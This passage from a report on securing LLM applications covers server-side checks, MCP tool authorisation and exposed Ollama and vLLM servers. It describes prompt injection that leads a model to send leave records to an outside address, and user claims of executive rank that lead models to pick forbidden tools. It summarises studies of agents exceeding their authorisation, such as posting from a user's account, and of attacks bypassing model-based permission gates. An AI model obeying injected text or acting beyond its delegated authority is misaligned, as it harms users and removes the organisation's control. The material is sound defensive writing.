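# Server-side authentication and authorisation for language models and their tools

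## Paths to a language model and what a server must check on each

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Organisations usually put one behind a chat page, connect it to company documents and to tools that look up records or send messages, and run the whole system as a set of ordinary network services. Server-side authentication and authorisation are the checks these services make before acting on a request. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request, and authorisation decides whether that caller may perform this action on this object now.

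Authentication and authorisation are decades older than language models, and most of the mistakes made with them in language-model applications would be familiar to anyone who has secured a web shop or a bank. The main differences are that more programs handle each request and that one of them, the model, generates further requests.

### One prompt from browser to data store

Suppose Ana opens her employer's assistant in her browser and types "How many days of leave do I have left?" Answering her takes eight components, with seven hops between them.

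The browser sends the prompt to the application server, the program that runs the chat product, along with a session cookie or an access token that Ana obtained by signing in. This is the only hop where the credential is certain to be hers.

The application server adds the system prompt (the standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation) and calls the gateway, which forwards requests to several models or tools and holds their credentials. The caller is now the application server, which usually presents its own API key. Some applications also write the user's name into a field of the request. *Access Controls*, part of an AI security guide from the research organisation RAND, separates identification from authentication, which verifies the claimed identity. A name in a field is only identification, so the gateway can trust it no further than it trusts the application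 server.

Next the gateway calls the inference server, a program such as Ollama or vLLM that loads the model and answers prompts over a network port. The gateway authenticates with its own key if the operator has configured the inference server to require one. The inference server then passes the text to the model. This hop has no credential because it is a computation inside the server, and no separate channel could carry Ana's permissions to the model.

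To find the leave balance, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. A program outside the model, the tool runtime, executes the call. The tool call carries no credential either. The runtime holds the credentials and, without a further check, will use them for any call the model outputs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the moment of the tool call as the basic unit of analysis for agents, systems in which a model chooses and calls tools over several steps. In the review's account, the model only proposes a call, and the surrounding system still has to authenticate the parties and decide whether to permit it.

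In the first of the two remaining hops, the runtime uses an access token to call a tool server, which offers tools to AI applications. In the second, the tool server calls the personnel database, usually with a service account, an identity that belongs to a program and often has wider access than any one user. The database returns a number, and the answer goes back along the same path.

Even if every server has correctly authenticated its immediate caller, possibly no component has checked whether Ana is allowed to read this leave record. If the service account can read everyone's records, the tool server may use its own authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it. A later section covers this "confused deputy" problem.

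The kind of credential limits what a server can decide. Surapani and colleagues point out that a static API key works for anyone who holds it, so the server cannot tell the intended application from a compromised one. A workload identity, which authenticates a running program, proves which program is calling but not on whose behalf. An assertion from a sign-in service proves that Ana signed in but does not authorise any tool call. The review concludes that no type of credential is enough on its own.

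Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol by which AI applications discover and call tools on other servers. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at the AI company Anthropic, whose *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the separate connectors that developers had been writing for every data source. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the AI application is the host, and it creates one client for each connection to a server. The server may run on the user's own machine or remotely. A client sends one kind of request to list a server's tools and another to call a tool by name. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol, so every request is now self-contained and any copy of a server can answer it. The Model Context Protocol project's announcement of that revision (2026)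 reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Authorisation is still optional under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Where a server supports it over the web, the client must send the access token with every request, and the server must verify that the token's audience field names that server.

### Authentication, authorisation and two kinds of permission

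The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal, the entity that the system holds accountable, access to certain information. Web servers use different status codes for authentication and authorisation failures. The Model Context Protocol specification prescribes 401 when the token is missing or invalid and 403 when the caller's permissions are insufficient.

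Authentication and authorisation can each be present without the other. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, notes that a signed-in user is often not authorised to use much of what a system can do, while an anonymous caller may be fully authorised to fetch a login page. An unauthenticated route, one that serves requests without establishing who sent them, is therefore a flaw only where the response should depend on who is asking, which is the case for nearly every route in a company assistant.

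Authorisation has two levels, and a server can get one right and miss the other. A function-level check establishes whether the caller may use an operation at all. Suppose each department has its own system prompt, which only administrators may edit. Ana, who is not an administrator, signs in and sends an edit to her own department's prompt. The server verifies her session, confirms that the prompt belongs to her department, and saves the change without checking whether her role allows her to edit prompts. The entry *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization*, in a catalogue of common interface flaws, has a similar case in which an ordinary user who knows where to find an administrator's function for listing all users can call it.

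An object-level check establishes whether the caller may access a particular record, file or conversation. For example, employees may read only their own conversations with the assistant, and Ana's request identifies a conversation by number. If the server checks only that employees may read conversations, Ana can change the number and read a colleague's. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives a similar example, in which a shop owner obtains another shop's financial information by substituting an identifier.

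Function-level checks are easier to centralise than checks on individual records. The 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) puts the tool's name in a request header, which the MCP project says lets gateways authorise calls without parsing the body. The record's identifier is normally in the body, so a gateway that reads only the standard headers can stop Ana from using a tool but cannot tell whether a call is for her leave record or someone else's.

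An MCP server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, is supposed to return a handle, a short string that the model repeats in later calls. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises that on an authenticated server such a handle is "a name, not a capability". Saltzer and Schroeder defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves authority when presented. A handle doesn't prove authority, so the server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, gives the same advice and adds that the check belongs on the server operator's side. The server can receive somebody else's handle because the model made a mistake, as well as through an attack.

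### Why the check has to be on the server

Ana's browser runs on her machine, under her control. She or anyone else who can reach the server can use another program to send the same requests or alter them however they like.

Suppose the company shows the "Edit system prompt" button only to administrators. The route behind the button still accepts requests, so a server that relies on hiding the button has no check. A script in the page that compares the user's role with a list before sending a request has the same weakness, because a caller can send the request without running the script. OWASP accepts such client-side checks as a convenience for users, but not as the deciding factor. For this reason, its verification standard, in the older edition that Cornucopia's *General Access Control Design* reprints, places enforcement on a trusted service layer.

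A secret address is hardly better, because addresses turn up in the code that the browser downloads, in old documentation and in server logs. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance. An address or identifier too long and random to guess gives more protection, but it works as a bearer token, a credential that anyone who holds it can use, including the recipient of a forwarded message. On servers without authentication, a handle can only be a bearer token, and the Model Context Protocol guidance calls for enough randomness and a limited lifetime. Where the server authenticates its callers, OWASP regards hard-to-guess identifiers as generally insufficient by themselves.

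An MCP tool server may return a shorter list of tools to a caller with fewer permissions, which is sensible because a model has no use for tools it cannot call. But a client can still send a call for a tool that isn't on its list, so the server must also check the caller's permissions on each call.

### Default deny and complete mediation

It helps to write the authorisation decision as a function:

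*decision(caller, action, object, context) = allow or refuse*

The form follows a definition from the US standards agency NIST that OWASP quotes, in which a system grants or denies a subject's operation on an object according to the attributes of both, the conditions of the environment and a set of policies. Authentication supplies the first argument, the caller. A function-level check uses the caller and the action, and an object-level check adds the object. Context includes the time, the device and the network. The function returns "allow" when Ana reads her own leave record from a company laptop, but should return "refuse" if she tries to edit that record or read her colleague's. For agents, Surapani and colleagues replace the single caller with an ordered chain of principals, from the human through the agent to whatever the agent has called, and add the scope of what the human delegated.

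Two rules for how a server should apply this function come from the 1975 paper's list of eight design principles. The first is fail-safe defaults, now more often called default deny, under which the server refuses a request unless a policy explicitly allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965, argued that the designers of a large system will consider some objects inadequately, and that refusing access to those objects is safer. They also observed that legitimate users complain when a missing permission makes the system refuse them, but in normal use nobody notices when a missing prohibition makes it serve someone it should have refused. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates the rule with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter.

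OWASP notes that an application that finds no matching rule will still either permit or deny the request. OWASP therefore advises developers to choose the outcome explicitly rather than inherit it from a software framework, whose defaults can change between versions.

The second rule is complete mediation, which means that the system checks authority for every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder drew consequences from it that apply directly to language-model applications. The system needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request. The rule also applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when debugging ports and administrators' shortcuts tend to appear. Stored permission decisions are suspect because they can become outdated. If a tool server stores the result of a permission check at nine o'clock and Ana changes department at noon, the server must update the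 stored result or it will keep applying her old permissions. MCP's move to self-contained requests fits this rule, because a server can no longer rely on a check it made when a connection opened.

### A company assistant with six routes

Ana's question passed through the components in a fixed order, but a good check at the front protects everything behind it only if there is no other way in. A route is any network path by which a request can reach the model, its tools, its prompts or its data. The company's assistant has six routes, which serve as the running example from here on.

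| Route | Who should be calling | Function-level check | Object-level check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current chat API | Signed-in employees | May this person use the assistant? | Is this conversation theirs? |
| Older version of the chat API, forgotten but still running | Nobody | The same as above, until somebody switches it off | The same as above |
| Inference server's own port | The gateway only | May this caller run prompts, or load and delete models? | May it use this model? |
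| Prompt-editing route | A few administrators | May this person edit system prompts? | Is this prompt in their charge? |
| Tool server | The tool runtime, on behalf of an employee | May this employee use this tool? | May this employee see or change this record? |
| Document index, which finds passages for the model to quote | The application server, on behalf of an employee | May this caller search, or also add and remove documents? | May this employee read each document that the search returns? |

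Developers probably gave most of their attention to the route in the first row, since employees use it. Someone who can reach the inference port directly bypasses the application server's sign-in, limits and logs. The older chat API may have been sound when the company wrote it, but it may predate a check that the current version has. The prompt-editing route is an internal convenience, but anyone who can use it can change the instructions behind every employee's conversation. A later section covers missing checks on application routes, including the case of Lilli, the internal assistant of the consultancy McKinsey.

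RAND's *Operate*, a catalogue of controls for deployed models, has entries that match several of these rows. It recommends restricting the model's interface to authorised users, issuing a separate token to each application, and keeping a central inventory of models in production. The inventory arguably comes first, because operators cannot add checks to a route they have forgotten.

### Why the number of routes matters

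A real application has more than six routes, because each operation on conversations, files, users and settings has its own. Each tool on a tool server is one more operation to check. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

An attacker needs only one missing check. Suppose that each of *n* routes lacks its check with probability *p*, independently of the others. A given route is sound with probability 1 − *p*, all of them are sound with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one is open is

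*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If *p* is 1%, the six-route assistant has about a 6% chance of having at least one open route. The chance rises to 39% with 50 routes and about 87% with 200, where an average of two routes would be open. To reduce the chance to 5% with 200 routes, developers would have to miss the check on no more than about one route in 3,900. The 1% is an illustration, and no one has measured the actual rate. Still, even a small chance of missing the check on each route can make an open route likely in a system with many routes.

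Neither of its assumptions holds in practice. A forgotten older version is far more likely to lack a check than the chat API that a team works on every week. If one of the six routes has a 50% chance of being open and the other five stay at 1% each, the chance that at least one is open rises from 6% to about 52%, nearly all of it due to that one route.

Real omissions are also correlated, because developers copy a new route from an old one along with its faults, or a single setting turns off authentication for a whole server. This makes a breach less likely but larger. If 200 routes are split into 20 groups of ten, and each group shares one configuration that is wrong with probability 1%, the chance of at least one open route is about 18%, compared with 87% if routes fail independently. The average number of open routes is still two, because each wrong configuration opens ten routes at once.

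If omissions cluster around shared code and shared settings, defenders can put checks there too. OWASP's verification standard, as reprinted in Cornucopia's *Access Control Architecture*, calls for all requests to pass through a single, well-vetted access control mechanism, to avoid "insecure alternative paths". Developers then have one mechanism to get right, and a new route inherits the check without anyone having to remember to add it. However, an error in the mechanism affects every route behind it and can go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that normal use does not reveal unwanted access paths, and they wanted protection mechanisms small and simple enough for reviewers to inspect line by line. A shared mechanism also covers only the requests that pass through it, and in the company's assistant, a caller who connects straight to the inference port bypasses it.

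## Why instructions to the model cannot stand in for a server check

Writing an access rule into the system prompt takes far less work than building a shared access control mechanism. Ana's employer could add a line telling the assistant to look up leave records only for the person asking. That would make the model less likely to output a call for somebody else's record. But if the tool server returns whatever record a call names, nothing else protects the other employees' records.

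### A tool call is only a proposal

A language model writes a tool call the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text given everything in its context. The context holds the employer's line, Ana's question, and any documents and tool results the application has added. Developers train models to give the system prompt extra weight, which makes the model more likely to follow the employer's line but does not guarantee that it will.

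A permission has to hold every time. Suppose a model wrongly discloses a record in one of every 1,000 requests for records the user may not see. A test with 100 such requests would probably find nothing wrong, yet over 10,000 requests the model would disclose about ten records. An attacker can also reword a refused request and try again. By the formula for open routes, an attacker with a 4% chance of success per attempt has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 independent attempts. A check in ordinary code may contain a mistake, but it gives the same answer to the same request every time, and once developers fix the mistake, it stays fixed.

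Outsiders also write some of the text in the context. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions into material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model acts on them. Suppose Ben works in personnel and is allowed to read all leave records and send email. He asks the assistant to summarise some job applications, and one of them contains text that leads the model to output calls that fetch leave records and send them to an outside address. Every server has authenticated its caller correctly, and Ben's permissions cover these calls. The applicant has misused the authority that the company gave to Ben, without having an account or stealing a password.

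Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, treats relying on the model in place of a server check as a confused-deputy problem. If the tool runtime checks only that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right type, the model supplies both the action and the only grounds for permitting it. Mellafe Zuvic adds that a server can stop a bad call without identifying its cause. An injected instruction or tampering during training can lead a model to produce the same call, and the same check stops it in either case.

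However, checking only Ben's permissions would not stop the email. The company also needs a rule about the task or the destination, such as one that bars sending leave records to outside addresses. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which covers systems of several agents, makes the more general point that authorisation independent of the model limits the damage from an agent that an attacker has subverted.

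*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes text that informs a decision from text that grants authority. Suppose a user lets an agent send a report to the company's contact at a partner firm. If a trusted directory lists Alice as that contact, the agent can use the entry to make a choice the user has already authorised. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would require a new permission, which the document cannot grant. Restricting text to a strict format does not give it authority either, since even a "yes" to whether a draft is ready for release counts only if it comes from someone with the authority to approve it.

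The Center for Internet Security, which publishes a widely used set of security controls, makes it a rule for MCP that authorisation "must never be delegated to the model". It requires the server or gateway to tie each request to an identity, validate the token and its scope and audience, apply access lists to tools and resources, and keep permissions to a minimum.

### Testing an allowlist in the prompt

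*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often models choose forbidden tools with and without a rule in the prompt. Uppala used 507 tools in MCP's format, modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub, and tagged each with a domain, such as payments, identity or analytics. Uppala also wrote 200 adversarial tasks, each giving an agent with a role in one domain an instruction that called for a tool from another.

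The tasks fell into four categories of 50. Some named the forbidden operation, and others only implied it. In "role escalation" tasks, the user claimed a rank or an approval that would lift the restriction. In multi-step tasks, a harmless request led up to a forbidden one. The model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from, depending on the domains.

Uppala ran every task under three conditions. With no guidance, the model received the tools of both domains. With an allowlist, it received the same tools and a system prompt that named the authorised ones and prohibited all others. In the third condition, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model selected a forbidden tool.

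| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The allowlist nearly solved the problem for Llama but made little difference to Qwen, which had the lowest rate without it. Chance does not explain the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals with the allowlist do not overlap (1.8% to 7.7% for Llama, 30.5% to 43.9% for Qwen). An operator therefore cannot use a model's behaviour without an allowlist to predict how well it will follow one.

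The highest single rate came from role escalation tasks, where Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool in 96% of tasks without guidance and still in 22% with the allowlist. In one task, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer asked an analytics agent for an urgent refund, and the model selected a payments tool. A server that reads the caller's role from a verified token would ignore such a claim.

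Each agent carries a signed token containing its role, and a policy file maps roles to domains. At discovery, when the client asks which tools exist, the proxy verifies the token and returns only the tools in the permitted domains. At call time, the proxy checks the named tool again before forwarding the request. This second check catches calls to tools missing from the list, which a model can output by mistake or because injected text supplied the name. On a single machine, the proxy took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds to process a discovery request, most of it spent on a database query, compared with the half a second to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

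### What the percentages and the zero mean

Uppala's percentages probably overstate how often a current assistant would misbehave. The tasks were adversarial, and the main experiment forced the model to call a tool on every request, so it could not refuse or ask a question. Uppala later made tool calls optional on 100 other requests that no authorised tool could satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed fewer than 20% of 140 legitimate requests, so its 99% does not simply reflect a better ability to tell good requests from bad.

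All three models are small, and two date from 2024. Uppala also tried only one prompt template and acknowledges that a more elaborate one might do better. The experiment is good evidence that an allowlist in the prompt can fail badly and unpredictably, but the rates do not carry over to other models.

The 0% result follows from the design, because a model cannot pick a tool that is not on its list. Testing more tasks could not have changed it. The result holds only if the tags and roles are correct, the signing key is safe, and the tool servers accept calls only through the proxy.

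The zero result also applies only to the choice of tool. Uppala's proxy does not compare a call's arguments with the caller's permissions, so an agent with a payments role could refund any amount to any account. Like a gateway that reads only the request headers, the proxy makes a function-level check and leaves the object-level check to another component.

That omission is common. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it.

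### Results for stronger models

Stronger models resist prompt injection better. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 19% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper ones in 60%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The gap matters because companies have a reason to run high-volume services on cheaper models.

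More recent models can do better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives results from 72 injection scenarios that the firm Trajectory Labs ran ten times each. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded on average 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic commissioned this comparison with its competitor, and Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. Even so, 0.09% is far below 4%, the lowest overall rate in Uppala's experiment with an allowlist in the prompt.

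An agent that resists injection can still exceed its permission. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply from the user's account. Across 6,864 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three agent frameworks, the agents exceeded their authorisation 19.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and its settings.

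More reasoning barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to misbehave more often than malicious injections did (23.5% against 17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing had a lower rate than those that did not (14.0% against 21.6%), but the consultation may not be the cause.

These rates are not comparable with Uppala's. Uppala's allowlist spelled out the limits of the task, whereas Zhang and colleagues often left them implicit in an ordinary request. Their sandbox also deliberately left the unauthorised action possible, so the study shows what happens when only the model's interpretation of a request limits its actions.

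A model cannot reliably follow even a clear rule if it lacks the facts to apply it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested agents whose system prompt permitted a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind the approval, still held. Partway through the task, the approval or one of those conditions changed. When the agents received no notice of this, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the now unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. A notice reduced those numbers to one and zero.

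These models nearly always followed the rule when told that the situation had changed. In many of the runs where they were not told, they had no way to find out. A better model would not help in those runs, because the current state of an approval is held on a server. A server that rechecks the approval as it makes a change can refuse the change even if the model has outdated information.

### The case for letting a model decide

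Fixed rules have a serious weakness of their own because somebody has to write them in advance. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, argue that good decisions depend on more circumstances than anyone can list. For example, whether a phone app should have a user's location depends on the app, what the user is doing, and how much the user minds. *LLMAC* (2026) goes further by proposing a language model as a single decision layer that would combine several traditional kinds of access control, with its decisions validated before they are enforced.

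Groschupp and colleagues collected 14,682 decisions about phone permissions, along with short statements of users' privacy preferences. Models matched the majority's choice in up to 86% of tasks. Agreement with individual users varied widely and fell as low as 27%. But when a user and a model disagreed, the user preferred the model's choice on reflection 49% of the time. The researchers assumed that apps would not try to trick the model, so the results apply only to judgement without an adversary.

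For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an auto mode in which a model-based classifier reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers, unlike the classifier, also grew less careful as the session went on.

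This is a strong argument for replacing a tired person with a model, but not for replacing a server check with one. The classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above the 17% Anthropic reported earlier, particularly because some file edits never went through the classifier. Rao, Zhu and colleagues also showed in *FragFuse* (2026) that attackers can bypass access checks made by a model.

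*From Alignment to Access Control* distinguishes policies that cannot be enforced deterministically from those that need guarantees a probabilistic method cannot give. "Do not send anything that would embarrass the company" requires judgement. "Employees may read only their own leave records" needs a guarantee, and a database can enforce it exactly.

### Models that draft or advise, and code that decides

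A model can help with complicated policies without deciding on each call. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues compile policy documents in advance into guard code that runs before each of the agent's actions. In FORGE, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), a model can translate written policy into formal logical rules. A separate monitor applies the rules to every action that passes through it, considering which earlier messages and documents could have influenced the action. One rule would stop the email in Ben's case, because it blocks external messages that may contain sensitive data and may have been influenced by untrusted text.

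Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, using Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Although the models had the full policy in their prompts, FORGE's monitor blocked at least one action in 33 of 150 combinations of task and model for the airline and 72 of 342 for the shop. The monitor gave a reason with each refusal, so the agent could correct itself. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, which suggests that most of the blocked actions were real mistakes.

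Strict rules can also interfere with legitimate work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, one FORGE policy cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should draft policy. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even when the policy is prepared in advance, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule used to check it. Palumbo and colleagues accept a model's draft but say that its rules aren't guaranteed to match the written policy, since the model may omit a clause or misstate a condition. They check that every written requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text, and they finalise the policy before the agent starts.

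The objection is weaker when the drafting model reads only the company's own documents and a person reviews the result, and stronger when a system writes its policy during the task. Conseca, described by Zhou and Zhang, is one such system. It derives its policy from context designated as trusted, so its safety depends on keeping outsiders' text out of that context.

Models can also advise on individual calls. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules, detection by a model and review by a person. If the model in such a combination can approve a call that the rules refuse, an attacker who fools it gains access that nobody granted. A model that can only refuse calls or pass them to a person does not add this risk, because fooling it gains the attacker nothing beyond what the rules already permit. Ana's employer could safely let a model hold an unusual request to export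 her leave history until she confirms it, as long as the database never releases anyone else's.

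## Model servers that answer anyone on the internet

An access check in a database or tool server does not protect an inference server whose own port is open to the internet. Researchers have found thousands of such servers. Anyone who can reach one can usually use it, because the software ships without a login and the operator never added one.

### How a private server becomes public

A server program listens on an address and a port. If it listens on 127.0.0.1, known as localhost, only programs on the same machine can connect. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections through all the machine's network interfaces, so strangers can reach it unless a firewall or a private network stops them.

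Ollama's documentation says that it listens on localhost (127.0.0.1), port 11434, by default, and an operator can change both the address and the port with one setting. Its local API does not require authentication. An operator could easily believe that it does, because client programs written for commercial services require a key. Ollama's example for such programs describes the key as "required but ignored".

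This design is reasonable on a single laptop. It becomes dangerous when somebody changes the listening address so that a team can share the model, but doesn't put a firewall or an authenticating proxy in front of the server.

Secondary reports conflict on whether Ollama is public by default, and the answer depends on how the operator installs it. Installing it directly gives a private server. Many people instead use Docker to run it in a container, a packaged program with its own isolated network. The container command in Ollama's documentation publishes port 11434 without restricting it to localhost. Docker warns that publishing a port this way is "insecure by default", because it opens the port to the outside world as well as the host machine. Someone who copies the command onto a cloud machine with a public address may therefore get a public server without having changed any setting. Docker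 also manages its own firewall rules, so a rule added with the machine's usual firewall tool may not block the port. Adding the localhost address to the command keeps the server private.

Proxies and tunnels can expose a server too. Ollama's documentation has examples for the web server Nginx and two tunnelling services, all of which forward requests without adding a login. The inference server behind such a proxy still listens only on localhost, so a reviewer who checks its listening address will find nothing wrong.

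vLLM has an optional API key, which the operator has to set. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* shows how to do so in a container and describes the result as "basic protection". According to vLLM's *Security*, the server checks the key only on routes whose addresses begin with one of four prefixes. Other routes on the same port work without it. One offers the same text generation as the protected routes, another pauses the server, and another updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An optional second interface, on a separate port, has no authentication at all. An operator who sends a chat request without the key and gets a refusal could wrongly conclude that the whole server is protected.

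vLLM therefore tells operators not to rely on the key alone. It recommends a proxy that forwards only the routes on an explicit list and blocks everything else. This is default deny applied to routes, and it also covers any route that a plugin or a later version adds.

The key has also failed on the protected routes. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 that let callers use the interface without the configured key. An operator who had also restricted the port to the gateway would have greatly limited who could exploit the bug.

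### The same mistake before language models

Powerful software without a login was common on the internet before many companies ran their own language models. *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) examined 25 popular programs for managing websites, databases, code and clusters of machines. Nine exposed sensitive functions without authentication by default, four had done so in older versions, and five did so after an easy configuration mistake.

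In June 2021 the researchers scanned the public IPv4 address space for these 18 programs. They found about 2.5 million hosts running at least one of them, of which 4,221 (under 0.2%) lacked authentication. The rate varied widely by program. Docker's management interface was open on 657 of 893 hosts (74%). Kubernetes, which also manages containers but does not expose its interface by default, was open on 495 of 706,235 (0.07%). Other differences between the people who run the two programs may explain part of this gap, but programs with insecure defaults were generally open most often, apart from website software that is vulnerable only during installation.

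Changing a default has limited effect because users can change it back. Jupyter Notebook, a tool for running code in a browser, began requiring a password by default in December 2016. Most of the insecure copies found in the 2021 scan were versions released shortly after that change. Karl and colleagues found many complaints from users locked out of their notebooks, and a widely read forum answer explaining how to remove the password.

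After four weeks, more than half of the 4,221 open servers were still online without authentication. Operators had secured only 3.2% while keeping them online, and another 43.2% had gone offline or behind a firewall.

### What each open function gives away

Strangers who generate text on an open server use hardware and electricity that the operator pays for, and sometimes a commercial model as well. Once an operator signs in to Ollama's cloud service, the local server authenticates cloud requests on the operator's behalf, including those that arrive through the local interface. A stranger who can reach the server's port could therefore use the operator's account, which is a simple confused-deputy problem.

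Text generation can also disclose information that the exposed service adds to the prompt, such as a system prompt or documents found by a search. In the company's assistant, the application server adds this material before the prompt reaches the port, so a stranger connecting directly to the port would get the model without it.

A server's list of models can identify its owner. Cisco found customised models whose names alone were enough to do this. The list also shows a thief which machines are worth using. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a survey from April 2026, sampled 254 servers in the European Union by requesting their model lists, and found that 17 installed models used a number format intended for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which suggests expensive hardware.

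Callers can also use Ollama's interface to download models until the disk is full, delete installed models, or create new ones with their own system prompts. The survey's author confirmed on a private test server that deletion needs no credentials. Deleting the model behind the company's assistant would stop the assistant working. Replacing the model could be worse, because Ana would sign in as usual and receive answers from a model that a stranger had configured.

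How useful tool calling is to an attacker depends on what the operator has connected. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found that 48% of some 175,000 Ollama hosts advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS describes these hosts as able to execute code and use external systems, but the figure comes from metadata about what the server and its models support, which does not show whether any program is there to execute the model's tool calls. A stranger who prompts an Ollama server directly will normally just get the tool call back as text.

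vLLM differs because an operator can connect tool servers to the inference server itself, although none is connected by default. Its demonstration tool for running code uses a container that may be able to reach the operator's internal network. An open vLLM server with this tool switched on could give a stranger much more than text.

Some open systems have tools attached. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, an investigation by the security firm Intruder, Marr found more than 2,650 installations on the internet of Flowise, a program for building agents, of which 92 were open. One listed its stored credentials, though not their values. Marr also found tools for writing files and running code.

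### Why the scans report such different totals

Published totals for open Ollama servers run from about 1,100 to 175,000. Most of the difference comes from what each team counted.

Cisco's researchers, whose September 2025 study gave the lowest total, took addresses from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They looked mainly for servers on Ollama's default port and sent each a simple test prompt. Their total could include only machines that Shodan had indexed and recognised as Ollama.

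Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a scan from the same month that covered every port. More than a quarter of the instances were not on the default port, so Cisco would probably have missed them. Censys counted 21,100 hosts in one day, but suspected that many were honeypots, decoy machines that defenders set up to attract and record attacks. Over 70% of the hosts in one large Amazon network offered 49 or more services, which is odd for a machine used to run a model. At the hosting company Hetzner, no host offered more than 26. Censys excluded every host with more than 45 services, which halved the total to 10,600.

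SentinelLABS counted every host it found in 130 countries at any time during 293 days of scanning, and described no similar step for removing honeypots. A cumulative count can be many times larger than the number of servers open at once. For example, if 20,000 servers are open on any given day and each stays open for an average of 38 days, about 526 new ones must appear each day to replace those that close. Over 293 days, the scan would record the original 20,000 plus about 154,000 new servers, or about 174,000 in all.

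Real servers turn over unevenly. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for roughly three-quarters of observations. Many of the hosts were on consumer internet connections, whose addresses often change. If the scan identified hosts by address, it would have counted some machines more than once.

Marr's team built its sample from public records of website certificates by picking host names that suggested AI software. It then sent a one-word greeting to the Ollama servers that listed a model.

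| Scan | What the total includes | Total | Answered a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, September 2025 | Servers found through Shodan | 1,139 | 214 (18.8%) |
| Censys, September 2025 | Hosts on one day, without likely honeypots | 10,600 | 1,500 (14%) |
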